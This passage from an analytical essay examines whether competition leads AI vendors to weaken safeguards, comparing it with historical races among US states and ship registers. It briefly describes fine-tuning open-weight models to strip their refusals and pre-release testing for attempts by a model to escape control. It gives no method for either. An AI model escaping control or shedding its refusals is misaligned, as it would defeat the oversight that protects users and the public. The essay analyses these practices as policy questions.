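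The replacement is also stricter than the zero-retention contracts these customers had before June, which ruled out any search across stored conversations. It looks like a better safeguard than those contracts, but a weaker one than the June rule would have been if customers had accepted it.

Competition was probably only part of the reason for Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic can't have consulted more than 100 customers in the day after OpenAI's post, so customers' objections must have started the work. OpenAI's offer may have hastened the announcement and made the temporary exemption harder to avoid. Anthropic's strict retention rule may also have encouraged OpenAI to monitor customers whose requests it had previously checked only one at a time. OpenAI complained in its post that some recent models came with compulsory retention, and presented its new monitoring as an alternative.

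By late November the two companies' terms had moved closer together. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days' storage as the default and described the new system as arriving in phases, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

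OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers after written notice, so a hospital that chose OpenAI in August for its promise of zero retention could still lose it. OpenAI may then store the customer's conversations in encrypted form without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may also keep suspicious conversations and have employees read them.

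### When the customer can punish the vendor

In a dispute over terms of use in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* recounts.

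OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted in principle that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, so its limits depended heavily on existing law and on technical controls it would run itself. Critics thought these terms could still allow broad surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI revised the wording within days. Anthropic sued the government in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

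Anthropic kept its safeguard and lost the customer, which found another supplier almost at once. A hospital that dislikes a vendor's terms can only take its business elsewhere, but a government can also threaten the vendor's sales to other customers. The supply chain label put Anthropic's business with defence contractors at risk, so keeping the safeguard could cost the company far more than one lost contract.

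Anthropic also gained something, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. Some people evidently liked the company's position, although publicity alone can increase downloads. Consumer downloads may bring in little money compared with government contracts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have accepted if Anthropic had never been a supplier, so it is unclear whether competition lowered OpenAI's standards. It is clearer that Anthropic's refusal couldn't by itself keep AI models out of the uses Anthropic objected to. A technical compromise had been possible on data retention, but not here, because the customer objected to the vendor having a veto at all.

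### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety policies allow for changes in response to what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk in the world has changed. It also promises to announce any adjustment publicly, check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

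The last promise prevents OpenAI from matching a careless rival, but if that rival loosens its safeguards further, OpenAI can loosen its own too. Two developers that both kept this promise couldn't push each other to keep loosening, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. The danger therefore comes from a developer that has made no such promise.

Anthropic revised its policy on catastrophic risks in February 2026, during the dispute with the military. The company now promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise lapses when rivals are close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The argument for this is that a company that stops alone, when others are about to build the same thing, may only let a less careful developer take the lead. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future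 of Life Institute, blames the companies, telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Both policies concern catastrophic risks, so neither explains why a vendor would loosen a filter for a hospital. A similar comparison with rivals is more relevant to customization when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. When Thinking Machines made this decision for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose, according to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

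It tested the models on dangerous knowledge, cyberattacks and a wide range of harmful requests, and the results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release for risks including weapons, self-harm and attempts by the model to escape control. They found no abilities that would meaningfully add to existing risks and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models.

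Thinking Machines also assumed that somebody would remove the refusals. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them again on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. These versions were still comparable to existing open-weight models. Because fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, this is a more realistic test of an open-weight model than measuring how often it refuses.

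The comparison has a weakness because each release changes the baseline for the next developer. If testers treat a 3% increase in hacking ability over the best existing open model as immaterial, ten releases that each use the full allowance would make the best open model 34% better at hacking, and all ten would pass. Safeguards could weaken in the same way if each developer only has to show that its own aren't much weaker than the last developer's. A single careless release would speed this up, because every later developer could use it as the baseline.

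The defence of publishing a model is that withholding it prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one. Nobody can recall the earlier model's weights, and keeping the new model private would deny it to hospitals and security researchers. This is a good argument for any one release but a weaker one as a policy for a whole industry, because small differences between models add up and a new model may be cheaper or easier to adapt than the one it resembles.

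Thinking Machines recognizes part of the problem, calling the comparison "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, and it plans to publish conditions for stopping. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities, regardless of what other developers had released, would stop the drift. But a company that adopted one alone might have to withhold a model while its rivals published theirs.

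### Developers that tightened safeguards

The Chinese developer Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable for the sake of safety. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it chose one of the few safeguards that customers can't easily remove.

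But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. Although Moonshot made its new model less dangerous than it could have been, the model it released is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A developer that applies the added-risk test now has a more capable open model to compare its own with.

A vendor that sells permissiveness can face bans and investigations, as Elon Musk's company xAI did over its chatbot, Grok. In 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to Grok's image generator. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

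In the terms of the two-vendor example, xAI had either underestimated L, the expected cost of loosening, or thought the extra users were worth it. The harm fell on identifiable people who could complain, and anyone could see the images on a public network. Harm from a loosened text model in a private business account would be much less visible, so Grok's troubles may not deter vendors from loosening such models. The troubles also didn't put off every large customer, as the Defense Department announced in the same month that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

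### Concessions that never become public

These cases became public because a company changed its terms for many customers at once, argued with a government or caused a scandal. They could understate how often vendors loosen safeguards under pressure, because a vendor that switches off a filter for one bank has no reason to announce it, while a vendor that tightens a safeguard may want the publicity. They could also overstate it, because journalists write more about broken promises than about safeguards that stay in place for years.

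The conclusion can also depend on which cases are chosen. Google's switch to filters that are off by default looks like evidence of a race, and OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service like evidence against one, though neither company said rivals had influenced its decision. Even in the data-retention case, where the dates are known almost to the day, nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had adopted the same rule.

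Vendors' sales records contain better evidence. A researcher with access to a year of requests for looser filters or reduced monitoring could check whether a vendor agreed more often when the customer had a rival offer. The researcher would have to account for contract size and the customer's reason for asking, since large customers probably attract more offers and may also have better reasons.

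## Jurisdictions that attracted business by lowering standards

A government that loosens its laws to attract business has to publish the changes, whereas an AI vendor can keep a concession private. Researchers can see which government changed a rule, when its rivals followed and where the businesses went. Some of the best records come from American states that competed for company charters and credit card lenders, and from countries that competed to register ships.

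### When competition between governments works well

Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people can choose public services much as they choose goods in a shop. Families who want good schools and accept high taxes move to one suburb, and people who prefer lower taxes move to another. With enough suburbs to choose from, everybody gets roughly the services they are willing to pay for. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each place offers and don't need to live near a job, and that nothing one suburb does helps or harms its neighbours. Stiglitz (1982) concluded in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* that this kind of competition is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions.

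In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab (1988) model towns that compete for factories, each setting a tax on investment and a limit on pollution. A laxer limit attracts investment, which raises wages, but the same residents breathe the smoke. If the residents are all alike and decide by majority vote, they don't tax investment. They tighten the limit until further tightening would cost them more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them, which is also the best choice for society. If a town does tax investment, however, a new factory brings in revenue as well as wages, and officials may accept too much smoke to get it.

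The result also depends on the smoke staying in town. Suppose a looser limit on smoke would raise a town's wages by 100 and cause 120 of damage. If all the damage falls on the town, its residents vote against the change. If half the smoke drifts over the border, they bear only 60 of the damage and vote for it, although the total damage still exceeds the gain.

Customers of AI vendors could sort themselves as Tiebout described, with schools choosing a strict vendor and hospitals a franker one. That would work well if any harm fell only on the customers who chose the looser model.

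### The contest for company charters

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. The law of the state it chooses governs disputes between its managers and shareholders, and that state collects an annual fee.

In the 1890s, New Jersey attracted many of the largest companies because its law let one company own shares in others, which most states prohibited. Delaware copied the law in 1899 and charged less. In 1913, New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed seven antitrust laws shortly before he became president. Large companies began to choose Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of these laws within a few years, but the business didn't return.

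By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware. In a 1974 article, William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, cited this figure and accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. He argued that managers choose where a company incorporates and that Delaware depends on the fees, so its lawmakers and judges favour managers at shareholders' expense. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for all states.

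Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and somebody could buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked, and competition would improve the law.

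Economists tested these theories by comparing the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing assets at Delaware companies and at similar companies elsewhere. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth up to about 5% more between 1981 and 1996, and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that small companies lost the advantage after 1996, and that larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, had none in any year from 1991 to 2002.

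Neither study suggests that Delaware law was worse for shareholders than other states' laws. But comparing states can't detect a race that lowered standards everywhere, because the difference in value would be zero if other states had copied Delaware's worst rules. Companies also choose where to incorporate, so those in Delaware may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned in 2002 whether states were competing at all, since most earned almost nothing from attracting public companies and made little effort to attract them. Romano notes in a review of this research that other countries with federal systems of company law have no equivalent of Delaware. In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Roe argues that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, which can take over an important question if Delaware handles it badly. If Roe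 is right, Delaware's lawmakers have had to worry about being too lax as well as too strict.

### Delaware loosens its law in 2025

Other states have since become more serious rivals. In 2001, Nevada shielded directors from most liability to shareholders and raised its fees. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, which was worth about $56 billion. Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its legal home to Texas. Dropbox later moved to Nevada and Coinbase to Texas. Delaware had good reason to worry, since it gets a quarter or more of its general revenue from companies that incorporate there.

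In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which made it easier for a company to do business with a shareholder who controls it. Such deals can harm the other shareholders. If someone who owns 60% of a company sells it a building for $10 million more than it is worth, the seller gains $10 million on the sale but loses $6 million as their own shares fall in value. The other shareholders lose the remaining $4 million.

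Under earlier case law, a controlling shareholder who wanted to protect a deal like this from close review by judges needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, unless the controlling shareholder is taking the company private. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) write in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* that a deal that meets the conditions is safe from both damages and court orders. SB 21 also limited shareholders' demands to see company records.

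Lawyers who follow Delaware describe SB 21, which amended Section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law, as a response to companies' complaints. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, traces the law to disputed decisions by the state's business court. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes it as an attempt to counter talk of an exodus of companies, which the press had called "DExit". Insurance Journal's headline, *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026), credits Musk with leading the change.

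An investor in the energy company Clearway challenged the law, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it on February 27, 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* notes that the decision was unanimous and praises the certainty it brings. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, groups it with other recent rulings that protect Delaware's business-friendly reputation. All these commentators except Insurance Journal are law firms, whose clients include many of the companies that benefit. The court decided only that the legislature had the power to pass the law and apply it to past deals, so the ruling is little evidence of whether shareholders are better off.

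Texas went further two months after SB 21. It let public companies set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of the shares, for anyone who sues managers on the company's behalf. In a company worth $100 billion, a 3% stake is worth $3 billion, which would rule out almost everyone except the largest funds.

These events fit Cary's theory better than Kahan and Kamar's. A few well-known companies left, and lawmakers loosened a rule that managers and controlling shareholders disliked. But shareholders, unlike people downwind of a factory, choose what to buy, and if the new rules cost them money, share prices should fall to reflect it. This protection is weaker for someone whose pension fund automatically buys shares in every large company, but it helps explain why economists still disagree about whether the competition has done harm.

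### How interest-rate caps collapsed

Before 1978, 37 American states capped the interest on credit cards, most at less than 18% a year, according to *Credit Card Industry Practices*, a brief by the consumer advocacy group Demos. Minnesota's cap was 12%. Banks there could also charge an annual fee of up to $15, and Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis charged $10. A bank in Omaha, Nebraska, began offering Minnesotans cards with no annual fee at Nebraska's rates, which were 18% on the first $1,000 and 12% above that.

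Marquette sued because it was losing customers, many of whom could save money by switching to the Omaha bank. Somebody who owed $100 all year would pay $22 in interest and fees with Marquette and $18 with the Omaha bank. The Omaha card was cheaper for anyone whose average debt was below about $167, and free for people who paid in full each month.

Federal law lets a national bank charge the interest rate allowed in the state where it is "located". Minnesota argued that an Omaha bank was located in Minnesota because it systematically recruited Minnesotans to use its cards in Minnesota shops. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 1978. It reasoned that the bank approved customers, granted credit and received payments in Nebraska, and that a location that changed with every purchase would throw banking between states into confusion. The justices accepted that mail-order credit might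 make it harder for states to enforce their interest rate caps, but left that problem to Congress.

The case mattered little outside the Midwest until Citibank used it. *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (Vanatta, 2015) describes how the New York bank mailed cards across the country, then ran into trouble when inflation raised the cost of borrowing. In June 1978 the average bank in the Visa network earned 19% of its card balances in interest and fees. It spent 7.7% on processing, 1.7% on fraud and bad debts, and 7% on borrowing the money it lent, leaving a profit of 2.6%. Citibank expected its own borrowing costs to pass 10% the following year, which on the Visa figures would turn the profit into a loss.

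New York capped Citibank's interest rates at between 12% and 18%, and a judge had forbidden the bank to charge a service fee. When the state's legislature wouldn't raise the cap, Citibank looked for a state that allowed rates of at least 22% and whose legislature was still in session and could invite it in. It narrowed the choice to Missouri and South Dakota. Missouri's bankers, angry that Citibank had already taken some of their customers, blocked the move.

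South Dakota had just removed its cap on interest rates. Vanatta shows that the state's own bankers had asked for this because high borrowing costs were making local loans unprofitable, and that the legislature agreed without knowing of Citibank's plans. The state made its bid for Citibank's business afterwards, in March 1980, when legislators voted 97 to 3 to admit out-of-state banks that would bring jobs. Notice & Comment, a Yale blog on regulation, is therefore only partly right when it describes Citibank offering its business to the lowest bidder and South Dakota winning the auction.

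The same law protected South Dakota's banks from outside competition. It let an out-of-state bank open only one office, in a place unlikely to attract local customers, so Citibank moved into an industrial park near the airport. The state would gain the jobs and taxes, and most of the people paying the higher rates would live elsewhere.

Delaware passed a very similar law in 1981. It also gave banks a tax rate that fell as their income rose, and required each newcomer to employ at least 100 people within a year. The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) found that Delaware and South Dakota accounted for half of the $72.4 billion increase in card loans at American banks between 1980 and 1987. Taxes from banks rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million a year in Delaware and from $3.2 million to $27.2 million in South Dakota.

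The table uses the Chicago Fed's figures to compare these states with five in the Midwest.

| State | Cap on card interest | Growth in card loans, 1980–87 | Bank jobs, 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Removed in 1980 | 207,876% | Up 75% |
| Delaware | Removed in 1981 | 24,375% | Up 347% |
| Illinois | Removed in 1981 | 36% | Down by 1,998 |
| Indiana | Raised from 18% to 21% in 1982 | 215% | Up 1.5% |
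| Iowa | Removed in 1984 | 319% | Down |
| Michigan | Kept at 18% | 110% | Down 4.2% |
| Wisconsin | Kept at 18% | 106% | Up 4.6% |
| United States | | 243% | Up 7% |

South Dakota's growth rate is so high because its banks started with only about $6 million in card loans. The states that followed gained much less. Illinois removed its cap within a year of South Dakota and still lost jobs, while Wisconsin kept its cap and added some. Followers may have avoided larger losses, and other changes in banking affected these figures, but a state that matched its rivals couldn't expect similar gains.

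### Why one permissive state was enough

After the Marquette decision, Minnesota's interest-rate cap applied only to banks located in Minnesota. If a resident accepted a card from a South Dakota bank at 20%, Minnesota's legislature could not limit the rate. The cap restricted local banks without protecting that borrower, and it gave those banks a reason to move their card business and its jobs out of the state. Even a legislator who strongly supported caps could reasonably vote to remove this one.

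Banks in a single state without an interest rate cap could therefore lend to the whole country by post, so South Dakota didn't need to be large or to persuade anybody. Minnesota's trade unions had complained during the case that a Nebraska law would set the rates Minnesotans paid, although Minnesotans had no vote in Nebraska. By 2003, according to Vanatta, almost three-quarters of American credit card loans came from states with 4% of the population.

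It is harder to say how many states gave up their caps because of competition. Vanatta counts 44 that had loosened or lifted interest limits by 1983, but inflation would have led some of them to do so anyway, as it led South Dakota to. Slides from the Atlanta Fed give a narrower count of 14 states that removed caps on card rates after the decision in order to attract or keep banks. Iowa is one of the clearest cases, because inflation had fallen a long way by 1984 and at least one major bank there had indicated it might move its card business if the cap stayed.

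States kept competing for banks after the caps were gone. In 1991, some South Dakota legislators worried that Citibank might leave for Nevada or Delaware. That year the legislature raised other taxes but cut the tax on bank income above $500 million, an amount only Citibank was close to earning.

Whether borrowers lost overall is disputed. Revolving consumer debt, which includes credit cards, doubled between 1980 and 1985 and passed $1 trillion in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy and Credit Card Debt* (1998) found no sign in national figures that card debt had greatly changed households' finances, but noted that no statistics existed on the overall finances of people who went bankrupt. In 2007 the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, told Congress that letting lenders set their own prices had helped them serve a wider range of people. *Entrepreneurial finance, credit cards,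 and race* (Chatterji and Seamans, 2012) found that more people started businesses in states that removed their interest-rate caps. The effect was especially strong for Black entrepreneurs, and larger in states with a history of racial discrimination.

Some of the people the interest-rate caps were supposed to protect benefited when the caps were removed. The same could be true of a safeguard that an AI vendor loosens for a hospital. Such gains are a reason to loosen a rule deliberately, after weighing them against the harm, but South Dakota's legislators had little reason to consider the harm to borrowers in New York.

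Some states are trying to bring caps back. The Corvallis Advocate's *Lawsuit Could Undo Oregon's Ban on High Interest Predatory Loans* (2026) reports that lenders had made more than 31,000 loans above Oregon's 36% cap since 2020, worth at least $61 million. A 1980 federal law gave state-chartered banks a right like the one the Omaha bank had won, but let states opt out. Oregon opted out, and trade groups for banks and online lenders sued in June 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *Banks, fintechs sue Oregon over interest rate opt-out law*). On December 3 a federal judge largely refused to block the cap (Megaw, 2026, *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap*).

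Colorado may have less success in capping out-of-state banks' rates. *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (Berry, 2026) describes appeals judges who seemed sceptical of the attempt in August. These disputes depend on whether a bank makes a loan where it operates or where the borrower lives. If the loan is made where the borrower lives, a state can protect its residents without persuading South Dakota to change anything. The 1978 decision would still exempt national banks.

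### Ships under foreign flags

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for its safety, its crew's working conditions and much of its taxation. Traditional maritime countries accepted only ships with local owners and often required local crews. An open register accepts foreign owners and crews.

Panama opened its ship register to foreigners in the early twentieth century. American owners used it in the 1920s to serve alcohol on passenger ships during Prohibition, and later to avoid American wages and labour laws. Liberia followed in 1948 with a register that Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, helped to set up. American staff ran it from the United States, ships never had to visit Liberia, and Liberia's government took a share of the fees. Owners paid a registration fee and an annual charge based on the ship's size instead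 of tax on profits, and could hire sailors from wherever wages were lowest.

Panama and Liberia together had less than 5% of the world's merchant tonnage in 1950 and about a quarter by 1980. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. Traditional maritime countries responded partly by creating looser registers of their own. Norway, for example, opened a second register in 1987 that allowed owners to employ foreign sailors on foreign wages.

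In the 1960s and 1970s, ships on open registers generally sank more often than those of the traditional maritime countries. The tankers *Torrey Canyon*, which spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, and *Amoco Cadiz*, which broke up off Brittany in 1978, both flew Liberia's flag. Liberia had collected fees from both ships, and their oil washed up on beaches in Britain and France.

A foreign flag is a poor indicator of a ship's safety today. Liberia improved its standards, partly because other countries began to inspect ships in their ports, and its fleet now has a good record. By then it also had more business to lose, since oil companies and insurers don't want a flag that gets cargoes delayed. The oldest and worst ships have tended to move to smaller registers with less reputation to protect.

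Sailors have benefited less. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions that has campaigned against open registers since 1948, counted 3,133 seafarers whom owners had abandoned on 312 ships in 2024, often without pay or enough food. Most of the ships flew flags that the federation opposes. As with credit cards, though, the change helped some people whom the stricter rules had kept out. Defenders of open registers say they created hundreds of thousands of jobs for sailors from countries such as the Philippines.

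In recent years some shipowners have stopped using real registers. When Western governments pressed Panama and Liberia to remove tankers that carried Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in breach of sanctions, many of the ships moved to laxer flags. Once those countries also removed them, some owners bought certificates from fake government websites. The tanker *Skipper*, which American forces seized near Venezuela in December 2025, was falsely flying the flag of Guyana. No country inspects such a ship, and its insurance may be worthless. Stricter rules at the large registers made it harder for these owners to operate, but left the most dangerous ships with no oversight.

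### How AI vendors compare

Credit card interest caps and ship safety standards weakened much more clearly than company law did. Citibank and the shipowners could move cheaply, and the places they moved to earned fees, taxes or jobs. Most of the harm fell on people who lived elsewhere. Companies can also move to Delaware cheaply, and the state collects fees from them, but investors can pay less for shares if they expect managers to cheat them.

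In the AI market, vendors are like the states, and customers such as the hospital are like the banks and shipowners. A hospital that customizes a closed model only through written instructions can change vendors fairly easily. One that has fine-tuned a closed model can't take the result with it, as OpenAI's customers learned when their tuned models shut down in October. A tuned open-weight model can move from one host to another, like a ship changing flags. But switching vendors is attractive only if the new vendor's model is good enough. A loan from South Dakota bought the same goods as one from New York, whereas a more permissive model is a poor choice for a hospital if it makes more medical mistakes.

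Vendors also earn money from the customers they attract, so Kahan and Kamar's objection that most states gained too little to bother competing doesn't apply to companies that depend on that revenue. The objection may apply to some developers of open-weight models, who earn nothing directly from a download.

Some of the harm from a model with looser safety defaults falls on third parties, as it did when spilled oil reached Brittany. But a vendor is easier to punish than South Dakota was, because victims can sue it, regulators can fine it, and other customers can leave. The comparison with credit cards is therefore closest when nobody can trace the harm to the vendor.

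South Dakota and Liberia also had very little business to lose when they began. New York and Britain already had large banks and fleets, and lowered their standards later or not at all. If AI vendors behave the same way, the first to loosen a safeguard will probably be a new or struggling company with few cautious customers to offend. Larger vendors would then have to decide whether to loosen their own safeguards to compete for the customers who left.

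## Cases in which standards rose or held

Citibank could move its card business out of New York and keep lending to New Yorkers because the law of its new home state set the interest rate. Carmakers can't avoid California's exhaust limits by moving, because the limits apply to every new car sold there. They must comply or give up the customers. Rules like this, which apply where the buyer lives, can spread to places that never adopted them.

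### California's car rules

California began limiting exhaust from new cars in the 1960s, mainly because of the smog over Los Angeles. Congress later barred the other states from writing their own car standards but let California keep stricter ones if it obtained a waiver, a federal permit now issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standard instead of the federal one, but they still can't write their own.

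In 1990 Congress raised the national standard for car emissions to roughly the level California had already reached, and California tightened its own again. Several north-eastern states then asked to adopt the new Californian rules. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes these events and uses the term "California effect" for the upward pull of a large, rich market on the places that trade with it.

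Carmakers' own interests are part of the explanation. Once a company has designed a cleaner engine for California, it has paid much of the cost of meeting a similar rule elsewhere. It may even welcome that rule, because rivals that don't sell in California would have to catch up. Vogel found this pattern in Europe in the 1980s, when German carmakers, which sold many cars in America, accepted strict exhaust limits more readily than French and Italian makers of small cars.

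Car emission standards have since spread much further. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over two decades and attributed the spread to countries' efforts to stay competitive in export markets. Saikawa counted 65 countries with such standards, 34 of them developing. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders*, found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to stricter countries tended to have stricter standards at home. Trade may not explain all of this, since exporting countries may also be getting richer and their residents may want cleaner air anyway.

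California's influence on other states seems much weaker for factory pollution. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, looked at overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. That makes sense, because a car pollutes the state where it is driven, while a factory pollutes the state where it is located, so California can refuse a dirty car much more easily than a clean car made in a dirty factory.

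### Five conditions for the Brussels Effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union spreads its rules without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. Companies adopt an EU rule to keep their European customers, then find it easier to follow the rule everywhere. Bradford's 2020 book of the same name develops the argument and its five conditions, which are market size, regulatory capacity, strict rules, inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

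When the EU tightened its chemicals rules in 2006, its market was so large that few companies selling chemicals worldwide could afford to abandon it, and the rules had a strong influence abroad. EU rules for metals did not, because most metal producers sell within one region. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use this contrast to add to Bradford's list the requirement that the same companies sell both inside and outside the strict market.

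Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. American and European written safety standards for toys are similar, but European authorities have recalled ten times as many Chinese-made toys. A toymaker that expects an inspection has more reason to comply. Capacity is also weaker when rules differ between member states, which is partly why European food safety rules have spread less.

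The rule must also be stricter than what other places require, or companies would have nothing to change. EU privacy law lets people have their data deleted or take it to another service. Jeremy Colvin found in 2019 that 58% of popular websites offered both options to Americans, who had no general federal right to either.

A target is inelastic if it can't easily move out of the rule's reach. A patient in Lyon will normally have a pacemaker fitted in France, so the manufacturer has to satisfy European regulators. Lending by post was far more elastic and could easily move out of New York's reach.

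Non-divisibility means that making separate versions costs more than making every unit to the strict standard. A second version of an engine, for example, needs its own design, parts and tests. Separate versions of software can be cheaper to make. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's capabilities in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

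### Do polluting industries move away?

In 1995 Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research on American manufacturing and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to the industry's competitiveness. Governments would have a strong reason to loosen strict rules if those rules drove most industry to places with weak ones, but the estimated effects on trade and factory location were mostly small or statistically uncertain. Pollution control was a small part of most companies' costs, and other rich countries had rules of their own.

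Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argued that earlier methods had hidden part of the effect. They studied American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Running pollution controls cost these industries an average of 1.2% of the value they added, but it cost producers of metals such as copper and aluminium almost 12%.

America imported relatively clean goods from Mexico, where labour was cheap, and relatively dirty ones from Canada, which has plenty of natural resources. Comparing industries with one another would therefore wrongly suggest that Canada's rules attract dirty industry more than Mexico's do. Levinson and Taylor instead compared each industry with itself over time, which removes lasting differences of this kind.

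A second problem is that trade changes the measured cost of regulation. Suppose an industry has two factories that each add 100 in value. The clean one spends 1 on pollution control and the dirty one spends 9, so the industry spends 5% of its value added. If strict rules push the dirty factory to Mexico, imports rise while the industry's measured cost falls to 1%, so regulation appears to have become cheaper.

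To correct for this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's pollution costs from the states where it was concentrated. Changes in a state's income, or in pollution from its other industries, could alter the rules a factory faced for reasons that had little to do with imports. The table shows how much net imports rose, in percentage points of the American industry's shipments, for each percentage-point rise in pollution costs as a share of value added.

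| Method | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different industries | −0.02 | 1.40 |
| Comparing each industry with itself over time | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Also correcting for trade's effect on measured costs | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The first figure for Mexico is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With both corrections, rising pollution costs added about $14 million a year to the average industry's net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. Levinson and Taylor's 2004 draft, also called *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, attributed to regulation more than half of the growth in trade in the 20 industries that regulation affected most.

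Later work mostly supports such an effect. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade flows, including Levinson and Taylor's, that all found stricter rules mattered. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and investment in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce. So Jaffe and colleagues were probably right that regulation doesn't determine where most industry locates, even though they had to rely on studies that tended to underestimate its influence.

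The size of the effect depends on how easily an industry can move. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005 that the industries with the highest pollution costs also tended to be the hardest to relocate. A smelter, for example, needs a large plant, cheap power and often a port. The pollution studies are therefore limited evidence that AI customers will stay with stricter vendors, since many of them can switch much more easily than a factory can move.

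### Do states follow each other only downwards?

Officials might weaken enforcement because they fear losing factories, even if few factories move. David Konisky tested this in 2007 with annual records of how American states enforced three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax enforcement when the states it competes with for investment are more lenient, but would have no reason to tighten it when they are stricter.

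Konisky found that states responded to their competitors' enforcement, but the response was not one-sided, so competition could raise enforcement as well as lower it. Enforcement might rise because residents compare their state with its neighbours, or because officials copy an approach that works.

These states competed under federal laws that set minimum standards, and the EPA could step in if a state neglected its duties. Konisky's result doesn't show what they would have done without those federal constraints. AI vendors that negotiate over a filter have no equivalent of the EPA overseeing them.

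### Congress withdraws California's authority

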